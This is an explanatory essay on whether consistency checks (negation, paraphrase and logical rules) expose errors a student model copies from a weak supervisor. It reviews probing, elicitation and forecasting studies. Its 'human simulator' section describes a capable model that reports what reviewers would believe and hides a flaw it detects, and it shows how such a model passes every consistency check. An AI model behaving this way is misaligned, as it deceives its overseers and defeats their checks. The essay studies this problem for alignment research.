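Suppose the supervisor mislabels a random 15% of questions. About 85% of the labels on any kind of question are then right, so answering correctly matches more labels than following any other rule. The student could match more only by memorising individual wrong labels, which would not help it predict the labels of new questions.

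Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in an experiment where the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. They trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's numerical representations of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first k numbers for each question. Its student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers by ignoring all but the first k. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

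The students were little more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels were substantially more accurate than those labels.

In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The students' accuracy came close to the supervisor's original accuracy. Training removed the random errors but not the regular ones, as the counting argument predicts. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, 80% of the labels on a myth still state the myth.

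Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and the students' accuracy varied widely. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest texts, the students began to learn the errors much sooner than they did with labels from a real weak model. A student that always answers wrongly about long texts would also pass negation checks, since it would get both the question and its negation wrong. This last point is only an inference from the rule, because the researchers did not count contradictions.

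### Why any yes-or-no rule passes a negation check

The reasoning about myths does not depend on what the rule is, as a short proof about Contrast-Consistent Search shows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method to find out what a language model knows even when its answers are false.

The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and gives the model two texts, one in which the answer is "Yes" and one in which it is "No". A probe reads the model's internal activations for each text and outputs the probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The researchers first subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. They then train the probe, without any labels, to minimise this loss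 for each question:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the squared violation of the negation check. The second term penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5, which would make the first term zero. It is small only if the probe gives one of the two texts a probability near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The probe answers yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

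Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. If that is right, a probe with a low loss has probably found the truth. On ten sets of questions, their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

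Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot tell truth apart from any other yes-or-no feature. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because h is always 0 or 1. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value because both terms are squares. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

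The rule h has a loss of zero whether it is "the answer is yes", "the question has an even number of letters" or "the supervisor would say yes". For 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. Only one is correct, but all of them pass every negation check if the model reverses its answer for each negated question.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected loss whose second term is small when either output is close to 0 or to 1. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 on a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 changes its answer from yes to no but leaves both terms at 0.01. The same change can be made on any number of questions, so for every probe and every set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Similarly, reversing both of a student's answers to a negation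 pair leaves its violation rate unchanged, whether this corrects two errors or adds two.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A real probe can use only features that the model's activations represent in a suitable form, which may not include the number of letters in a question. The feature the probe learns depends on which features are most prominent in the activations and on details of the training. The proof also covers only consistency under negation, and other consistency checks rule out some of these answer sets.

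### Probes that find an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the probes find in practice. Using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, which had been good on the unchanged prompts, fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly.

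In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The researchers chose her opinion at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected by her opinion, but it showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated that opinion five times.

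The examples in a third prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never stated her answer to the question being asked. The Contrast-Consistent Search probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave the answer Alice would give about companies, while still doing relatively well on other topics.

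These results do not prove that the models represent what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, when the prompt states her opinion, the probe may only detect whether two words in the text match. Either way, the probe tracks something consistent other than the truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, with distractions that were less artificial, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The methods included probes, questioning the model directly, and training on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. In one task, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

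When the researchers added a professor's opinion, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead added extra punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense of one solution, most stayed within 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more prominent to the model.

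The result was clearer on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each of which had one label for correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When used to judge correctness, every method except certain combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. A method's answers can therefore be consistent with each other even when they answer the wrong question, since a statement that is left-wing is not also right-wing.

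The researchers tried a remedy proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). The method groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to reduce the effect of prominent features, but it did not noticeably improve accuracy when the prompt contained the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues did not test students fine-tuned on weak labels, so their results do not measure how often such students copy a supervisor's opinion. They also did not test richer consistency checks. But weak labels that agreed with the prominent feature would make the problem worse, because training would reward the student for following that feature. The researchers warn that a method can fail unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

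### Human labels without contradictions

People can also be consistent and wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a task on which language models are much better than people. The task is to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be by the man. The consistency check is that the two posts cannot each be more likely than the other.

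Five people labelled examples for the study. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% were correct on the examples used to instruct the model and 60% on the test examples. Llama 3.1 70B reached about 80% accuracy with correct labels, and about the same with labels that the researchers' method produced without human help. A consistency check would give the human labels the same result as labels that were all correct.

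Consistency may have been easy here, since a person who picks one of two posts can contradict herself only if she sees the pair again in the other order. The 60% figure is also approximate because there were only 100 test examples. Even so, a supervisor giving these labels would be little better than chance, and swapping the order of the posts would not reveal her errors.

Internal Coherence Maximization starts from a few random labels and adds or changes labels one at a time. It favors sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it removes contradictions as they arise. Most of its success seems to come from the predictability criterion, since removing the consistency rule often left the best accuracy unchanged.

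Requiring labels to be predictable from each other makes it harder for an arbitrary set to score well, but it does not guarantee the intended answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested their method on pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They labeled that poem the better one, without telling the model about this preference. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's existing standard for a good poem is unrelated to the sun. Ranking poems by quality and ranking them by whether they mention the sun are both consistent, so a consistency check could not show which ranking the researchers wanted.

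They also compared their method's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. Llama models did substantially better when prompted with the method's labels. This need not contradict Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors are easy to overcome. The errors in the method's labels came from the model's own understanding of the task, so it would probably have made many of them anyway, while random errors in a prompt give it conflicting evidence about what the task is. The comparison provides little evidence about errors that come from a different supervisor's rule.

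### The human simulator

A model that is more capable than the people supervising it could learn the rule "say what a person would say". Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this possibility in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and called such a model a human simulator.

Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe, and a strong model can detect a flaw that no reviewer would notice. The model could learn to report its own assessment of each program (an honest model) or to predict the reviewers' labels (a simulator). Both give the same answer on every program that the reviewers judge correctly. When a program has the hidden flaw, the reviewers label it safe, so the simulator matches the label and the honest model does not. If the reviewers are right about 85% of programs, the honest model matches 85% of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all of them.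 Training on the labels alone therefore favours the simulator.

Paraphrasing the question does not help the evaluator here. The reviewers would call the program safe, deny that it is unsafe, and deny that it has a serious flaw. A simulator that predicts all three answers correctly passes every consistency check, even though the model's activations may contain the information that the program is flawed.

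Burns and colleagues found that their largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes the least, but they warn that this could be misleading. Their students had not practised predicting the output of smaller language models, whereas future models will probably have learned from human text to predict what people think and say. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be much easier than copying a small model. The researchers conjecture that, of two equally capable students, the one better at imitating its supervisor's labels will outperform that supervisor by less after ordinary fine-tuning. Their experiment with linear classifiers supports this, but only for very simple students.

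### Whether more checks would expose a false picture

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that negations and paraphrases are too few to be a fair test, because every fact is connected to many others. A student that believes the brain myth probably also knows that a small stroke in almost any part of the brain can cause lasting harm. These beliefs conflict, because most small strokes would be harmless if nine-tenths of the brain did nothing. To keep the myth without contradiction, the student would have to be wrong about strokes too, and then about what doctors see in their patients. Each added error gives an evaluator another place to find a contradiction. Accurate beliefs don't require such errors, so an evaluator who asks enough varied questions should find that only accurate models pass.

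This reply has some logical support, because connected questions have far fewer consistent sets of answers than unrelated ones. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers. If the questions instead ask whether a city will get more than 10, 20 and so on up to 100 days of snow, only 11 sets are consistent.

Burns, Ye and colleagues also describe a model that is wrong about everything. It passes negation and paraphrase checks but fails when the evaluator combines statements. Suppose A is true and B is false. The model says that A is false, B is true and "A and B" is true, but "A and B" cannot be true if A is false. Checks with "and" and "or" can therefore show which of two opposite sets of answers is true, at least for a model that can combine statements correctly.

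However, more checks alone cannot identify the true answers, because they rule out only logical impossibilities, and most false beliefs are logically possible. For example, eleven sets of answers about snow are consistent, and the evaluator has to wait for the winter to learn which is right.

The conflict between the myth and strokes is also not purely logical, because it depends on the fact that damage to unused tissue would do no harm. The check is sound only if the evaluator is right about this, and any check that relies on such facts is in part a comparison with ground truth. People can build these checks and catch a model's mistake when they know many facts close to it, but they know fewer of these facts on questions where the model is far ahead of them.

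Farquhar and colleagues object to the reply for a different reason. They expect that powerful models can represent other people's beliefs, because this helps to predict what people write. Such beliefs satisfy the same consistency properties as knowledge, so adding more properties need not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues also expect there to be too many such sets of beliefs for someone to list them and pick out the model's own, because a model trained on the internet would benefit from representing the views of many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. These are predictions, as their experiments tested only simple negation methods.

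Some rules are still easy to catch with a different kind of check that changes the feature the rule depends on. Alice's opinion has no effect on whether a review is positive, so an evaluator can reverse her opinion in the prompt and require the same answer. A model that always repeats Alice would fail every time. The evaluator could likewise add comments to a program, or move the professor's support to the other solution.

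Such a check works only if the evaluator has thought of the feature and can change it without changing the right answer. That is possible for a stated opinion or a program's comments, but not for a myth about the brain, because no edit to the question removes the myth and keeps the subject the same.

### Whether the supervisor's own beliefs are coherent

Consistency checks are most likely to reveal copied errors when the supervisor's false beliefs conflict with each other. A student that copied those beliefs exactly would also copy the conflicts, which would show up as violations. Weak models often contradict themselves. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) cites two studies from 2020 in which language models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on more than half of Fluri and colleagues' negation checks.

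Students need not inherit these contradictions, though. Suppose a supervisor answers 100 questions and their negations, and gets 15 of the original questions wrong. Nine of the 15 are about myths, and the supervisor gets their negations wrong too. It answers the negations of the other six correctly, so it contradicts itself on those. The students learn from the supervisor's labels on questions like the original ones, without negations, and they understand negation better than the supervisor does.

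| | Violation rate | Both answers wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Student that learns the rule behind all 15 errors | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Student that learns only the nine myths | 0% | 9% | 9% |

The supervisor made six mistakes in only one version of a question, and the first student makes them in both versions, so it is more consistent than its supervisor but less accurate. The second student found no pattern in those six errors and ignored them, much as the students in Burns and colleagues' third experiment overcame random errors added to a supervisor's labels. Neither student violates a consistency check, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart or detect the nine myths that both still repeat.

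A supervisor's contradictions help the evaluator only if the student learns them too, which is more likely if they follow a pattern. For example, a supervisor that regularly overlooks the word "not" could pass on that habit if its labels included negated questions. Better supervisors will probably have fewer contradictions to pass on, just as GPT-4 had fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo, and the errors they still make may be harder for this method to detect.

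People's answers can change with the wording of a question, so a human simulator that predicts a person's response to each exact wording would reproduce those changes and fail some consistency checks. A simulator that predicts what the person believes, and answers every version of the question from that belief, would pass them all.

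## Experiments that force a model to be consistent

If contradictions and errors were closely related, removing a model's contradictions would make it more accurate. Correlations across models can't test this, because general ability may improve both consistency and accuracy. A better test is to make one model's answers more consistent and measure whether they also become more accurate.

### Asking for consistency in the prompt

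Fluri and colleagues used prompt changes as a simple stand-in for training to try to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 more consistent in their forecasts. Developers can train and test a model on only a limited number of consistency checks, so the researchers wanted to know whether improving on one kind of check carries over to the others.

For negation, the new prompt told the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together, so the model reasoned about the same pair whichever question the evaluator asked. For paraphrases, the prompt told the model to restate the question in a standard form and answer that, in the hope that all four wordings would lead to the same restatement. The table gives the share of checks with a strong violation (a score above 0.2).

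| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

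The negation prompt cut GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs. With the same prompt, its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 sets, and its Bayes' rule violations rose from 30 to 35 out of 51. Chance could explain increases of five, but the prompt clearly didn't improve the other checks as it did negation. The paraphrase prompt didn't reduce paraphrase violations, which rose in both models. Fluri and colleagues say the models did not always arrive at the same restatement and the extra instructions probably confused them.

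Most of the events were years away, so nobody could measure whether the forecasts became more accurate. The negation prompt gives the model no new information about the event, so it may only make a wrong forecast consistent.

### Using the trader's prices as forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses the trader's prices from their arbitrage metric as improved forecasts. Given a question, it generates the related questions for a consistency check, asks the base model for the probability of each, calculates the trader's prices and returns the price of the original question.

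For a paraphrase pair, the trader's price is found by averaging the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], of the model's two probabilities. If the model gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, which average to 0.22, or a probability of 0.555. For a negation pair, the program averages f(A) with 1 − f(not A) in the same way.

The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program corrects the question to about 0.55 using the second wording, and the second wording to about 0.65 using the third, so the two still disagree. Repeating the correction on the corrected forecasts shrinks the gap. After four rounds, each forecast is a weighted average over five wordings.

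Each round multiplies the number of model calls. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only three checks: Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. They applied ExpEvidence up to four times in a row, with a new related question each time.

The table compares GPT-4o-mini with its four corrected versions on the news questions, after four rounds. The fourth column averages the published violation scores on the seven checks that none of the corrections used.

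| Correction | Negation checks failed | Paraphrase checks failed | Average violation, seven other checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpEvidence | 53% | 18% | 0.019 | 0.173 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| None | 43% | 27% | 0.033 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 0.064 | 0.201 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 0.044 | 0.202 |

Correcting forecasts to be consistent under negation and paraphrase nearly eliminated violations of those two checks. But the five forecasters ranked in exactly the opposite order on negation as on accuracy, so the one that failed the fewest negation checks had the worst Brier score.

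Correcting for negation probably made the forecasts worse because the model forecasts negated questions less well, and arbitrage weights both answers equally. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to an event that does happen and 0.6 to its negation. The corrected forecast is 0.62, so the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.14. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the GPT-5.1 forecaster studied by Yuan and colleagues also did worse on negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals.

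The seven other checks were much more informative about accuracy. Ranking the five forecasters by their average violation on these checks gives almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The only mismatch is between the two worst forecasters, whose Brier scores differ by 0.001. All five are versions of one small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, the checks that the corrections did not target kept some connection to accuracy, while the negation check lost it.

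The Paraphrase and ExpEvidence corrections lowered the Brier score by 5% and 6%. Paleka and colleagues had expected ExpEvidence to improve accuracy because each related question brings in new considerations, but they found no clear evidence that it did and concluded that ArbitrageForecaster does not reliably improve forecasts. Even if the gains are real, consistency may not have caused them, because the corrected forecasts pool several answers from the model, and averaging noisy forecasts often improves accuracy without any logical rule. Testing this would require a forecaster that averages repeated answers to the same wording, which none of their versions did.

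### Training on outcomes and consistency together

Yuan and colleagues included this comparison and several others. GPT-5.1 first searched the web and gave a probability and a short explanation for each question from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Each question belonged to a cluster of about seven, made up of the original and its generated negation, partition and nested chain. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each cluster with its probabilities and explanations and gave a revised probability for each question.

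They trained the smaller model to minimise a sum of three terms with nearly equal weights:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × consistency violations

The Brier term covers only the original questions, because the researchers did not observe outcomes for the generated ones. The other two terms cover the whole cluster. The test questions appeared between May and July 2026, after the release of the Qwen model, so the model could not have learned their outcomes in pretraining. Of these questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series such as economic statistics, and each group counted for half of the score.

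The method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement, and reduced the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The Brier score improved by 20% on the negated questions, whose outcomes follow from those of the original questions.

Several simpler versions of the method show which parts mattered. In the table, negative numbers are improvements over the original GPT-5.1 forecasts, and the last column combines negation and partition checks.

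| Method | Reads GPT-5.1's explanations | Trained on outcomes | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the consistency term | Yes | Yes | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method, given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | Yes | Yes | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | No | No | −6.6% | −42% |
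| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | Yes | No | −5.8% | −18% |
| Projection onto the nearest consistent forecasts | No | No | −2.8% | −100% |
| Full method without the explanations | No | Yes | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every constraint | No | No | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every violation. The first, projection, moves the forecasts in a cluster by the smallest amount that makes them consistent. A theorem by Predd and colleagues guarantees that this lowers the total squared error over the cluster, but the gain on the original questions was only 2.8%. The second was to give GPT-5.1 the questions, its earlier probabilities and a list of constraints, and tell it to revise the probabilities to satisfy every constraint. Its revised answers were consistent but less accurate.

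Leaving the consistency term out of training is the most direct test of whether consistency itself improves accuracy. The Brier score fell 9.7% without the term and 9.3% with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.70). The test could have missed a small benefit, but the consistency term did not produce most of the gain.

Violations fell by about half even without that term, so training for accuracy also made the forecasts more consistent. Reducing violations further did not make the forecasts more accurate. This fits the view that better forecasting reduces contradictions, as general ability seems to do across models, but removing contradictions does little to improve forecasting.

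GPT-5.1's explanations made a large difference. Without them, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about the same as projection, even though it had learned from outcomes. This result supports Yuan and colleagues' idea of using the reasoning to decide which forecast to change. GPT-5.1, with the explanations but without training, improved the score by 5.8%.

Averaging ten independent GPT-5.1 runs on each question also improved the Brier score, by 6.6%, and the full method was not significantly more accurate than this averaging (p = 0.21). Averaging uses no logical relations, so the gains of ArbitrageForecaster's Paraphrase version could also have come from pooling answers.

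Averaging also helps separate the random and systematic parts of GPT-5.1's contradictions. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them cuts the random part of a squared gap to a tenth and leaves the systematic part unchanged. The squared gap fell by 76% on negation pairs, so about 85% of it was random variation between runs. It fell by only 21% on partitions, so about three quarters of that gap was systematic. This forecaster's negation violations therefore mostly reflect noise that averaging a few more runs would remove, while its partition violations usually reflect a repeated mistake in how the model divides probability among outcomes.

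Yuan and colleagues also value consistency apart from any gain in accuracy, since a person making a decision can't easily act on forecasts that conflict. Their ablations support including the consistency term for that purpose, because the model trained with it had far fewer violations and was not measurably less accurate.

### Training without outcomes

Without ground truth, an engineer can't include a Brier term in training but can still train on logical rules. Li, Gupta and colleagues did this in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither. One such rule is that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B must contradict A, whatever the sentences are about.

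A rule like this is either true or false, but training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues converted logical rules into such penalties by treating truth as a matter of degree. A model that gives "A contradicts B" a probability of 0.9 and "B contradicts A" only 0.3 would receive a penalty, and training would push the two numbers closer together. Because the penalty does not depend on the right answer, it also works on unlabelled examples. Li and colleagues report that enforcing rules can make a model both more accurate and more consistent. But the penalty is zero whether both probabilities are 0.9 or both are 0.3, so the rule alone can't determine which is right.

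*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to models that look up documents before they answer. During training, the model answers several paraphrases of a question and is rewarded for how similar each answer is to the others. The method never uses the correct answer. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the paper compares this method with training that rewards word overlap with the correct answer.

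| Reward during training | Accuracy judged by a language model | ROUGE (word overlap with the correct answer) | Consistency of content across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the correct answer | 52.0% | 37.4% | 47.5% |
| Similarity between answers to paraphrases | 59.0% | 23.5% | 59.3% |

The paper concludes that rewarding agreement improved both consistency and accuracy. This is the best evidence here that consistency training without labels can help, since the judge gave the higher score to the model that never saw a correct answer. But the two accuracy measures disagree. The competing reward, word overlap, is also crude, because a correct answer in different words earns little and a wrong answer that differs by one word can earn a lot. The higher score may therefore be due more to the weakness of that reward than to the value of agreement. A model that gives the same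 vague reply to every paraphrase would also earn a high similarity reward.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested the value of a consistency rule by removing it from Internal Coherence Maximization. The method searches for labels that maximise

U = α × P − I

Here P is how predictable the labels are from each other, I counts the logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The model contradicts itself if it labels two different answers to the same question as true, or if it labels each of two replies as better than the other.

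On TruthfulQA, removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, the method almost always failed without the rule, with the search giving every comparison the same label. If every label is "true", each is easy to predict from the others, so P is high although the labels carry no information. The rule prevents this because "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" can't both be true of the same pair.

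The rule thus mainly keeps the search from returning a useless answer, and results varied more without it. Wen and colleagues add that predictability probably enforces more complicated kinds of consistency that simple logical rules miss. If so, broader consistency may matter more than the experiment suggests, but it depends on what the model already knows, and an evaluator can't check it with logic.

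They also compared their method with Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe to be confident and consistent under negation. The probe was right on 67% of the mathematics questions, 63% of TruthfulQA and 53% of Alpaca, compared with 77%, 91% and 68% for their method. The setup favoured the probe, because the researchers reported its accuracy at the best-performing layer and used the true labels to decide which direction meant "true". The two methods differ in more than their scoring, so the gap does not isolate the effect of predictability, but consistency and confidence were far from sufficient on TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

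### Scoring a model on checks it has practised

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues' own program could lower violations without improving forecasts, so they warn that the law could apply to consistency if developers train on it.

Yuan and colleagues' results show how misleading the score can become. Their model kept 48% of its original negation and partition violations after training without the consistency term and only 14% after training with it, but the two versions were equally accurate. An evaluator who had only the violation figures would strongly prefer the second. An engineer choosing among student models has the same problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents found a recipe that rewards a student for reversing its verdict when two replies swap places. A swap check would make that student look better than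 one trained with plain fine-tuning, whether or not it judged replies more accurately.

One precaution is to train a model on some checks and score it on others. The evidence on how well this works is mixed, but in two cases improvement on one kind of check did not distort the results on the rest. Fluri and colleagues' negation prompt did not help GPT-4 on the other checks, and the checks that ArbitrageForecaster had not used still tracked accuracy.

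*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports much broader transfer between closely related checks. Its method, LoGIST, trains a model on the logical structure of problems so that it gives the same answer to logically equivalent versions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on problems written as implications. They then rewrote test problems using standard equivalences, such as replacing "not both A and B" with "not A or not B", and counted how often the answer changed. The average rate fell from 31% to 15% with one reinforcement learning method (PPO), from 36% to 20% with another (GRPO), and from 20% to 16% with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. The rate fell for all four kinds of rewriting, including forms absent from the training problems.

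A model trained on one kind of equivalence may also become more consistent on related kinds. That helps if the goal is a consistent model, but it makes a held-out check less reliable, because a low violation rate on that check could be a product of the training. The held-out check needs to differ from the training checks in more than its wording. For a model trained on double negation, for example, conditional probabilities would be a more independent test than De Morgan's laws.

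Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random from a large pool, or training a second model to find the checks that the first is most likely to fail. They expect that a forecaster can pass a wide variety of checks only if it has a consistent picture of the world. Searching for checks that a model fails would make it harder for the model to succeed with a few tricks, such as answering 50% to everything. It would not expose a student that has adopted its supervisor's picture of the world if that picture contains no contradictions.
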